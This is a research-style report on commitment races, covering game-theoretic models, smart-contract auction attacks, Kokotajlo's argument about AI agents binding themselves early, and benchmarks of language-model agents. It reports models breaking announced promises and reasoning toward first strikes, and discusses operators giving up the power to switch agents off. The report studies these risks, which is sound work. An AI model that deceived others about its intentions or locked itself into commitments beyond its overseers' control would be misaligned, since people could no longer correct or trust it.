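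Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same whatever order the agents commit in. They prove that a resilient game remains resilient if fewer agents can commit. A game is trivially resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is already every agent's favourite outcome. Another escrow contract, in which an arbitrator settles disputes and is usually right, is also resilient. A false dispute would expose the seller to the arbitrator's mistakes, so the seller has no reason to force one, and the threat would not be strong enough anyway. A designer can therefore prevent some of these attacks by choosing a different contract for the same trade.

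Checking whether a game is resilient can be very difficult. An agent with 20 separate two-way choices has about 3.5 billion possible commitments, because at each choice it can leave both options open or remove either one. An efficient method exists for two agents who can see every move, but the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. In a complicated negotiation, agents might find a threat that works but be unable to tell whether someone else could exploit them.

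Absolute commitments can also create a race to commit first where none existed. In the earlier price market, a leader could fix only its own price. It earned 57.1 and its follower earned 58.9, so each firm preferred to follow. Now suppose the leader can threaten to give its product away unless its rival commits to a price of 10.25. By a calculation made for this report, the rival could earn at most 32 by refusing. If it complied and the leader charged 7.65, the rival would earn slightly more than 32 and the leader about 84. Both firms would therefore have a strong reason to commit first.

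### First-mover attacks through smart contracts

Blockchains auction the limited space in each new block of transactions. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) and *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach show how a bidder could use a smart contract to get a place in a block for almost nothing.

Suppose three bidders compete for two places. They value a place at 6, 8 and 10 respectively, and all know these values. In an ordinary auction, the second and third bidders would each offer just over 6 and gain about 2 and 4. Now suppose the third bidder deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if both others commit to bidding even less, and just over 6 otherwise. If the others comply, the third bidder takes one place and they draw lots for the other. Their expected gains are 3 and 4, compared with 0 and 2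 in the ordinary auction, so both comply. The auctioneer's revenue drops from about 12 to almost nothing.

This attack fails if the middle bidder values a place at more than twice what the lowest bidder does, because the middle bidder then prefers the ordinary auction. With more bidders, the attack works best when their valuations are similar and they don't outnumber the available places by too much. Landis and Schwartzbach show that, in theory, it also works against the fee system of Ethereum, a major blockchain. They add that understanding such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

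*Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) describes a race to launch contracts that recruit participants for an attack on a blockchain. Launching first brings an advantage, so all players should launch as soon as possible, at nearly the same time. The paper suggests that this rush could weaken the attack, presumably because no contract has time to gather visible support before the next one appears.

A blockchain puts all contracts in a single order, which could prevent clashes like the one between Schelling's crossed letters. Developers could write their contracts to lapse if a rival's came first. But the people who assemble blocks decide the order, and they can already profit by inserting their own transactions just before or after someone else's, as described by Sun and colleagues. They expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position too, perhaps by disrupting the network so that rivals'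 commitments don't get through.

### Which limits prevent a race in 2026?

A limit on AI agents helps prevent a race to commit first if it keeps them from binding themselves or lets them withdraw in time. Other limits leave an agent bound but make its commitment harder for others to believe, which can be more dangerous.

The main protection is the operator's ability to retrain, patch or switch off a model. If rivals know this, an agent gains little by making a demand early, and if two demands clash, either operator can withdraw its agent's demand. But an operator that wants to move first has a reason to give up this control. Switching off the model will not recover money the operator has locked in a smart contract, and if the contract imposes a penalty unless the agent acts, switching off the agent would trigger the penalty.

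A language model isn't bound by its statements of intent, and researchers have begun to measure how often models break their promises. Models may rush to make demands if other agents believe these statements, though they can still back down, but they have no reason to hurry if other agents ignore them. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law doesn't generally recognise an AI agent as a person that can be held liable for breaking an agreement. The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable, so courts could enforce an operator's commitments even when the agent's own statements aren't binding.

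Unreadable weights and hidden copies mostly make an agent's commitments less credible. An agent may back a demand with a real deposit while its rival suspects that another copy of the agent is free to negotiate. The rival may then make its own binding demand, and neither side can withdraw without a loss. Such doubts reduce the pressure to commit early only if agents expect them before they commit.

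Differences between copies are a bigger problem for cooperation than for threats. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself stops cooperating when one developer installs an update, but a fixed demand backed by a deposit can still work. Dafoe and colleagues observe that unconditional commitments are usually easier to make than conditional ones. Unconditional demands may therefore become practical before the conditional commitments that people hope will prevent conflict.

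The cost of proofs and deposits gives agents a reason to wait before committing, as construction costs do for firms. But slow checking adds to the danger, because it gives a rival more time to make an incompatible commitment before the first one has been checked.

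## What happens when both sides lock in

In the earlier entry example, an incumbent that bound itself to flood its market if a newcomer entered kept the newcomer out and earned 144. Suppose instead that neither firm is in the market yet, and both decide at the same time whether to bind themselves to enter and to produce 24 units if the other enters too. A firm that didn't bind itself can then see what the other did and stay out.

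In this example, computed for this text, neither firm has a setup cost. If only one commits, it earns 144 and the other earns nothing. If neither commits, they share the market and earn 64 each. If both commit, they produce 48 units in total, but buyers would take only 30 even if the product were free, so the price falls to zero and each firm loses the 144 it spent on production.

As in the earlier timing game, each firm wants to commit only if its rival won't, so each may decide at random. When the rival commits with probability *p*, a firm expects 144(1 − *p*) − 144*p* from committing and 64(1 − *p*) from holding back. These are equal when *p* is about 0.36. If each firm commits with that probability, both end up committed 13% of the time. Each then expects to earn 41 on average, 23 less than if neither could make the threat. In the timing game, where firms could bind only their output,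 the loss was 6.

More generally, if each firm loses *X* when both commit, each commits with probability 80/(80 + *X*).

| Loss to each firm if both commit | Chance that a given firm commits | Chance that both do | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 69% | 48% | 20 |
| 144 | 36% | 13% | 41 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.5% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.006% | 63 |

When a clash would be more damaging, both firms do better on average because they commit much less often, but only if they know how bad the clash would be. If the real loss is 1,000 and both firms think it is 144, each still commits 36% of the time and loses 68 on average.

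### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI agents might bind themselves before they understood such risks. The argument has five steps:

1. Some advanced agents will choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences, and will ignore how the incentives they face came about.
2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost it more, and it threatens others if it expects them to give in.
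3. When two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. Each agent has a reason to bind itself early, while it still knows little, although they would all do better if they all learned more first.
5. Some of these early commitments will be incompatible, and agents that can't withdraw them will have to fight.

Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. He compares the fourth step to the centipede game, in which both players gain if the game continues but each wants to be the one who ends it. He argues that the stakes are high enough to deserve much more thought, though he does not present disaster as the default outcome.

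Agents can end up fighting even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

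These two ideas of fairness can lead to quite different divisions. Suppose two agents have 100 hours of computing time to divide. Every hour is worth the same to both, but the second agent can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 hours for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent has bound itself to fight for 67 hours and the second to fight for 50, no division satisfies both.

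### What "first" means

For Kokotajlo, which agent moves first depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose one agent fixes its demand on Monday and another on Friday. If the Monday agent correctly predicted the Friday agent's demand and adjusted its own to fit, the Monday agent is the follower. It doesn't need to have read any code, because a good enough prediction has the same effect.

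Thinking about a rival can weaken an agent's position. If the agent works out that its rival won't yield, it will yield itself, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to yield. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, second players did better by refusing to look at the first player's demand, as long as the first player knew they had refused. An agent in Kokotajlo's race might go further and refuse to think about its rival at all.

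Kokotajlo considers the pressure to commit first strongest in "acausal" bargaining, where agents never communicate and only reason about what the other would do. An agent can't bluff there, because others respond to its thoughts themselves. Agents that deal with each other directly face a milder race, since a guess about a stranger's program is usually too uncertain to force anyone to give in.

### Reputation and refusal

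The second step is the easiest to attack, because giving in to one threat may invite others. Kokotajlo accepts this objection for everyday cases, since even a purely calculating child won't hand lunch money to a bully if that would lead to much more bullying.

But reputation is a better defence against small threats than against large ones. Suppose an agent loses 10 each time it gives in, and resisting once would end the demands. If it loses 50 by resisting, then resisting is worthwhile when it prevents more than four later demands. If it loses 1,000, resisting has to prevent more than 99.

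Critics also point out that people seldom make devastating threats, and ask why AI agents would. Kokotajlo replies that a person can't take on a lifelong vow at will, but an AI system might do so by altering its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may matter less to them. People also do threaten and fight each other, especially where no authority stops them. The post mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

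The point about code applies mainly to agents whose operators have given up the power to patch them or switch them off.

An agent could also refuse to give in on principle. Suppose some rivals in the two-firm market enter despite the threat and produce their usual 8 units. The firm that made the threat then has to produce 24 units and loses 144, while the stubborn rival loses 48. Without the threat, the firm would have earned 64 against any rival. The threat is therefore worth making only if fewer than about 28% of rivals would ignore it. If stubborn rivals are more common than that, and firms know it, no firm makes the threat and the stubborn rivals avoid the loss.

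A milder rule is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100, and A considers 50 fair. If B demands 60, A accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. B then expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this the "Fair Policy" and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or chooses demands in response to it. An agent that uses the policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demands to avoid being exploited, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. A rival that has already committed to demanding 60 will get it about five times in six, and the rest of the time both sides get nothing.

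The policy can also fail between two agents that both follow it. In the computing-time example, the second agent would reject the demand for 67 hours slightly more than a quarter of the time, even though the first agent sincerely believed that 67 was fair.

DiGiovanni doubts that we can count on capable agents all arriving at the same idea of fairness. Agents may enter high-stakes negotiations before they are very capable. Two agents that agree on the theory of rational choice may still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different habits. Even so, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

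### Could a superintelligence easily solve it?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the fourth step. It argues that agents are under no great time pressure. An agent has to bind itself before it reads its rival's commitment, but it can decide when to read. The only other deadline is the point at which it has done so much computing that others can no longer simulate it to find out what it decided.

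Two careful agents might still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share is below 51%. These cuts lead to further cuts, and each side ends up with 47%. Without the second penalty, an agent could gamble by demanding 70%, hoping the other would give in, and still keep 49% if it didn't.

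The rule works well only if the agents nearly agree. By this report's calculation, each side's share falls by three points for every point above 50% that both sides demand. Two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands for 67% leave nothing. The post assumes that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps, which is much the same as assuming they share an idea of fairness.

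The post's author had doubts about the solution within days. On 13 April, the author conceded that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately while deciding what to commit to, and gave the solution a 75% chance of working. An update on 16 April described a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that turn themselves into what the post calls rocks with ultimatums, which make one demand and can't negotiate.

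A careful agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to a rock that had adopted its ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This spares the careful agent a fight without encouraging ultimatums, because the exception covers only agents that didn't know about it. But if careful agents all reason this way, the agents that bound themselves with the least thought win. The author now claims only that the rule can keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

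The argument about time pressure also assumes that an agent can control what it learns. But a rival can announce its commitment publicly, or record it on a blockchain that the agent has to read for other reasons. An offer may also expire before the agent has finished thinking.

### Acting as if it had committed earlier

Another proposed solution is for agents to be updateless, meaning they choose a policy without regard to later information. In Chicken, an ordinary driver who sees that the other has thrown away the steering wheel will swerve. An updateless driver asks which policy would have looked best before seeing the wheel thrown away. If a policy of never swerving would probably have persuaded the other driver to keep the wheel, the updateless driver goes straight, even though this now means a crash.

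Such an agent seems to have no need to hurry. It can wait until it faces a threat, work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and then do that. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent some foolish commitments, if the agent can act this way and others can tell that it can. For example, an agent that had never heard of another fair way to divide the prize could adopt it after learning about it.

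It would not prevent clashes, however. Two updateless agents disregard what they learn about each other's demands, so they are in effect choosing simultaneously again. In the two-firm market, committing is worthwhile for a firm that thinks its rival is less than 36% likely to commit. If each firm initially puts that chance at 20%, it expects 86 from committing and 51 from holding back, so both commit and each loses 144. DiGiovanni makes the general point that risking a conflict can be reasonable given what each side believes beforehand, even if everyone regrets the conflict afterwards.

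Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". When Kokotajlo first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad the resolution couldn't be made binding.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) suggests that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated settings, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and coordinate less well. Soto also questions the expectation that superintelligences will be clever enough to cooperate. Expecting them to manage tasks that seem impossible to us is usually sensible, but in bargaining an agent's opponents also become more capable, and so harder to predict.

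Much therefore depends on whether the agents start with similar beliefs, as copies of one model might.

### Why bargainers make incompatible demands

Economic models produce similar clashes without assuming that anyone has thought too little. In 1982, Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas about bargaining into a formal model. Two bargainers make demands, and if these are incompatible, each can stand firm or back down. Backing down brings a loss whose size only that bargainer knows. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement can occur, and if backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

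A simplified example, computed for this report, shows why weak commitments may not be safer than strong ones. Two people are dividing a sum of 100, and each can try to commit to demanding 80. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, the other person accepts the remaining 20. If both succeed, both people get nothing, and if neither does, they split the sum equally.

Suppose the other side is trying to commit, and each side's attempt works with probability *q*. If my attempt works and theirs fails, I get 80 instead of 50. If both work, I get nothing instead of 20. Trying is therefore worthwhile if 30(1 − *q*) is greater than 20*q*, which means that *q* is below 60%, because the other side's attempt is then likely enough to fail. If the other side isn't trying, trying is worthwhile whatever *q* is. So when *q* is below 60%, both sides try, and they end up with nothing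 in *q*² of cases. At 50%, a quarter of negotiations fail and each side expects 37.5, instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried.

Larger demands also give the other side less reason to hold back. If both sides would demand 60 out of 100, trying to lock in is worthwhile only when attempts work less than 20% of the time, because a side that gives in still gets 40. If both would demand everything, a side that gives in gets nothing, so it has nothing more to lose from a clash. Trying is then worthwhile whenever the other side's attempt might fail.

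In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, bargainers can attempt binding commitments at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly ruled out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. If attempts sometimes fail, only one outcome remains, and in it conflict occurs with probability *q*², the chance that both sides' attempts succeed. In the example above, if attempts work 80% of the time and both sides demand everything, 64% of negotiations fail and each side expects only 18. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side gets everything, and in the third, conflict is likely.

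These results change if commitments wear off at random, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014). The bargainers still begin with incompatible demands, but they reach agreement once one side's commitment wears off, so the clash causes a delay instead of a permanent loss. If each commitment lasts a year on average and is equally likely to wear off at any moment, the first of two will wear off after about six months on average. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the eventual terms are.

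Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) explain in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that models predict efficient agreements when both sides know what each would lose by backing down and can choose whether to do so. Commitment then typically affects only how they divide the gains. This favours agents that back their demands with visible deposits over agents that hide how much they would lose by retreating. Dutta examines an intermediate case, where these losses become public only after the demands have clashed.

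Chlaß and Miettinen also tested binding commitments with people, who divided 12 euros in pairs. A proposer made a final offer, which a responder accepted or rejected. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first simultaneously bind themselves to a minimum share.

In theory, a selfish proposer should avoid committing, since it can always claim whatever the responder's commitment leaves. The responder should then demand 10 euros. In practice, both sides mostly committed to about half. In the late rounds, disagreement cost them almost no money, while people playing the ordinary game without commitments were still rejecting offers.

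Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. They also discuss a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment. If responders had held back for fear of a clash, knowing should have changed what they did. The participants seem to have avoided conflict because they shared a sense of what was fair. AI agents that learn from human writing may share it too, but in disputes like the one over computing time, it isn't obvious what an equal split would be.

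### Demands that cross unseen

Even agents that would rather follow than clash can end up in conflict if they can't see each other's commitments immediately. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's, like Schelling's letters crossing in the post.

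The risk depends on how long this verification delay is compared with how often agents commit. Suppose one agent has just bound itself, and the other, as long as it has seen nothing, commits at an average rate of λ. The chance that it does so within a delay of *d* is

1 − *e*^(−λ*d*).

| Verification delay | Chance of a clash at a rate of one commitment per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.03% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% |
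| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

The risk depends only on the commitment rate multiplied by the delay. If agents commit once a minute on average, a one-minute delay is as dangerous as a one-hour delay is in the table. Faster agents therefore raise the risk unless verification speeds up by at least the same factor.

The formula assumes that agents don't become more cautious when the delay is long. In the earlier bargaining example, demanding 60% was worthwhile only if there was less than a 20% chance that the other side had bound itself. An agent that understood this would make the demand if the delay was one minute, but not if it was one hour. Short delays can therefore still do harm, because each agent is right to accept the risk. At a risk of 1.7%, about 17 in every 1,000 such negotiations would end in deadlock.

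The agents could try to avoid deadlock by making their demands revocable. Each would demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this may not work, because an agent that knows its rival will withdraw can safely bind itself to a high demand with no such exception. Each agent may therefore prefer to keep its own demand unconditional.

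## How language-model agents behave in tests

When students could choose whether to commit early, most avoided aggressive commitments and punished people who made them. Language models might behave the same way because they learned from human writing, or they might pursue profit more single-mindedly. Researchers have now tested models in simulated markets, group games and wars, where they can see whether the models favour whoever arrives first, keep their word and strike before a rival does.

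### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to find the cheapest business that meets all the customer's requirements.

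The agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and mostly ignored the third. The models tested included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the weakest case was below that range: when GPT-4.1 was choosing contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference.

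The agents seem to have accepted the first offer that was good enough, without waiting to compare it with others. Their choices depended on when an offer arrived, not on where the business appeared in the search results. When the researchers varied the order of three identical businesses in those results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often.

An agent that accepts an early offer without waiting for others loses nothing if the later offers are no better. But customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit minus the prices they paid fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that hasty acceptance contributed, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early.

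Sellers in such a market would have a strong reason to compete on speed. If a sale is worth 10 to a seller, responding first instead of third adds about 4.7 to its expected profit even in the weakest case. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race for response speed. Sellers could spend much of the gain on faster systems, as in the earlier races to adopt a technology.

A Stackelberg leader gains because its rival sees its output and produces less, whereas the first seller here gains because the customer stops looking, even if rivals never learn what it offered. The customer's operator could remove much of the first seller's advantage by making the agent wait a minute and compare all the offers it had received.

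*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, on 3,600 hotel bookings. Five small models chose the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time. The other 23 depended less on list order. But each model saw all its options at once, so the test doesn't show whether newer models still accept the first offer to arrive. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the better models ignored list order but still took the first offer they received.

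### Do models do what they announce?

An agent can't gain much by announcing a demand early if others expect it to back down. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often nine models act differently from what they publicly announced, using six games for groups of three to five. In one game, each player can catch up to five fish, but nobody gets anything if the group catches more than an average of three each. Each model saw what it and the others had announced, then had to say what it would actually do.

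The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. They did so in 72.9% of cases where it would help them without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% of cases where they would gain at the group's expense. Another model, GPT-5.1, classified most of the explanations for more than 20,000 broken announcements as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

However, the researchers assigned these announcements to the models and tested every possible combination, including many that a sensible player would never have chosen. They also instructed each model to maximise its own outcome, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise. The 56.6% is therefore good evidence that a statement in a prompt doesn't bind a model, but a poor estimate of how often models would break promises they made themselves.

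In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced its intentions in turn, and chose an action after seeing all the announcements. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
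|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project limited by the least effort) | 61.9% (someone must volunteer or all lose) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (diners split a restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (a bar is enjoyable only if under half go) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned over 90% of the breaks in advance. The difference in design may explain why the other study found low awareness. An agent that has to plan both what to say and what to do will naturally consider whether the two should match, while an agent given a ready-made announcement may never think about it.

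Breaking an announcement was sometimes unselfish. When all five diners were Llama agents, they typically announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left all of them better off. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they all ordered expensive meals and earned a third less.

The results were more worrying when groups mixed different models. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the others said they would order one too, but the others then ordered expensive meals.

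The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcement. Its earnings fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and to −0.10 with Claude because it believed announcements that the other agents didn't have to follow. Second players in Poulsen and Roos's bargaining experiment were also better off not looking at the first player's move, although in that experiment the first player had actually moved rather than just announced a move.

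The volunteering and bar games resemble Chicken more closely. An agent that convincingly refuses to volunteer can leave the job to someone else, and an agent that will certainly go to the bar gives others a reason to stay at home. Earnings differed between models by less than 0.40 in both games, even though a good night at the bar was worth 10. If announcements worked like commitments, some models should have gained a lot from them. Announcements might have had more effect if agents had been unable to withdraw them.

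### Contracts, mediators and readable strategies

Models do much better when they can make their agreements binding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games where players acting in their own interest end up with less than if they had cooperated. The scores below are averages across all the models and games, with 0 for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating.

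| What the agents could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with a detailed history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with a short history | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator | 0.70 |
| A contract | 0.80 |

A mediator acts for the players who delegate their decision to it, following a published rule that depends on which players delegate. A contract moves money between players according to what they do. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1, so even a selfish player cooperates.

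The agents had to design these contracts and mediators themselves. Each made a proposal, and they voted to choose one. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weaker model could benefit from a stronger model's contract.

The gains weren't evenly shared. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

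The experiment shows that models can use binding agreements well, but it did not let any agent bind itself first and leave the others to adapt. The games also offered little reason to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival does best to defect whatever the agent has committed to, so an unconditional commitment gains nothing.

Programs that can read each other's code can make conditional commitments, which could help in such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests whether models understand such programs. Given the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to predict whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. An agent that relies on such a model would usually read a rival's published code correctly but would sometimes be misled, as with the unreliable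 reports discussed earlier.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After every ten moves, both agents could look at the last pair of programs and write new ones. The agents reacted strongly to each other, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no sign of responding to the opponent's previous one. Agents told to use deception did not do substantially better than their opponents.

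Each agent could replace its program after ten moves, so an agent that wrote an aggressive program was committed to it for only that long. Both agents also rewrote their programs at the same time, so neither could commit first. The experiment is better evidence that models will adapt to a rival's published strategy than that they will hurry to publish their own.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the recipient's written strategy and then decides whether to keep 60 units or split them equally with the recipient. Glass paired nine strategies in every combination and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what each dictator would do. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions.

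Strategies that shared only under certain conditions did best. The highest score, 59.1, went to a strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows either both to share or both to take. Claude settled on sharing.

Two of the other successful strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, ended up in conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with everybody, because such generosity supports selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit an unconditionally generous player. Each therefore punishes the other for following a different standard of good conduct, much like the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example that had committed to different ideas of fairness.

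Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly influenced which strategies spread, Chivalry almost disappeared from about 80% of random starting populations. In the rest, Chivalry survived and Cooperation coalition almost disappeared. Chivalry generally needed a substantial head start to survive. This suggests that developers who publish their agents' rules first could shape which rules later agents face, even if agents never race each other within a negotiation. But the models in this study only interpreted the strategies, and the results depend on which nine strategies Glass included.

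### Chicken and first strikes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In each scenario, two sides chose between two actions at the same time. Across all scenarios, the models failed to choose what was best for both sides together in 39% of cases.

Models did better in the 379 Chicken scenarios, with an average score of 77%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% and Qwen3 8B scored 36%. The score measures whether the two sides' total payoff was as high as possible. In Chicken, that total is often the same when one side yields as when both do, so the 77% is not the share of cases in which both sides backed down.

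A high score is compatible with a lot of aggression, as long as the other side usually yields. As a rough calculation, suppose an outcome counted as best whenever at least one side yielded, and each side decided independently. Each side would need to yield only 52% of the time to reach a score of 77%, and both would yield in just 27% of cases.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to testing when agents act. In each period, two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack alone, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, each between two copies of the same model.

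| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

*The last column covers only games in which someone attacked.*

In the basic version, almost every attack came in the first period. The agents' private reasoning included arguments for striking before the other side could. Letting the agents send messages cut the number of wars by about a third, even though the messages were not binding. Models that often break promises may still reassure each other, at least when both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack.

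The agents in this game choose when to attack, and an attack can't be undone. But it doesn't work as a commitment, because the game ends before the rival can respond. The agents also had a reason to attack besides making a rival yield. In any single period, attacking gives a better result whatever the other side does, as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, by contrast, an agent would rather yield than fight a rival that is certain to attack.

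More detailed simulations have also produced escalation. Chupilkin cites wargame experiments, including a 2024 study by Rivera and co-authors, that often found a strong tendency to escalate and large differences between models. In a study Kenneth Payne published in February 2026, three models played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they produced compliance, which makes it risky for an agent to rely on its rival backing down.

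League and Dawson argued in September 2026 that the cause of escalation in AI wargames is unknown and may be the design of the tests. This is plausible for Chupilkin's game, where the prompt offers only "attack" and "do nothing" and ranks being the only attacker as the best outcome, so a model may attack because it has understood the instructions. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often these models would start a real conflict. The differences between versions of the game are more informative, since the actions and the basic ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

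### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have let language-model agents choose when to make an irrevocable commitment that a rival can see and respond to. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes models as leader and follower, but assigns the roles in advance. The claim that AI agents would race to commit therefore rests on theory and indirect evidence.

A good starting point would be the two-period timing game that Huck and colleagues gave to students, who chose outputs from 3 to 15 units. Agents would replace the students, and software would enforce their early commitments, whatever they said later.

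Agents can be compared with two earlier results, the students' behaviour and the mixed equilibrium, in which each firm commits to 10 units 40% of the time and both do so in 16% of games. If agents committed to 10 or more units as often as the equilibrium predicts, and cut their output when a rival had already committed, the theory of commitment races would look more relevant to them than it does to people. If they punished aggressive leaders as the students did, they would have less to gain from racing to commit first.

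A few changes to the game would help explain whatever the agents did.

| Change | What a profit-maximising agent should do | What the change would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot see early commitments | Produce 8 units | Whether agents commit in order to influence a rival |
| Agents can withdraw their commitments freely | Ignore early commitments and produce 8 units | Whether agents distinguish a binding commitment from an announcement |
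| Both firms pay a fine of 15 if both commit | Commit 20% of the time instead of 40% | Whether the danger of a clash restrains them |
| Firms choose prices for similar products | Prefer the rival to lead | Whether agents hurry even when following is better |

*Predictions computed for this text.*

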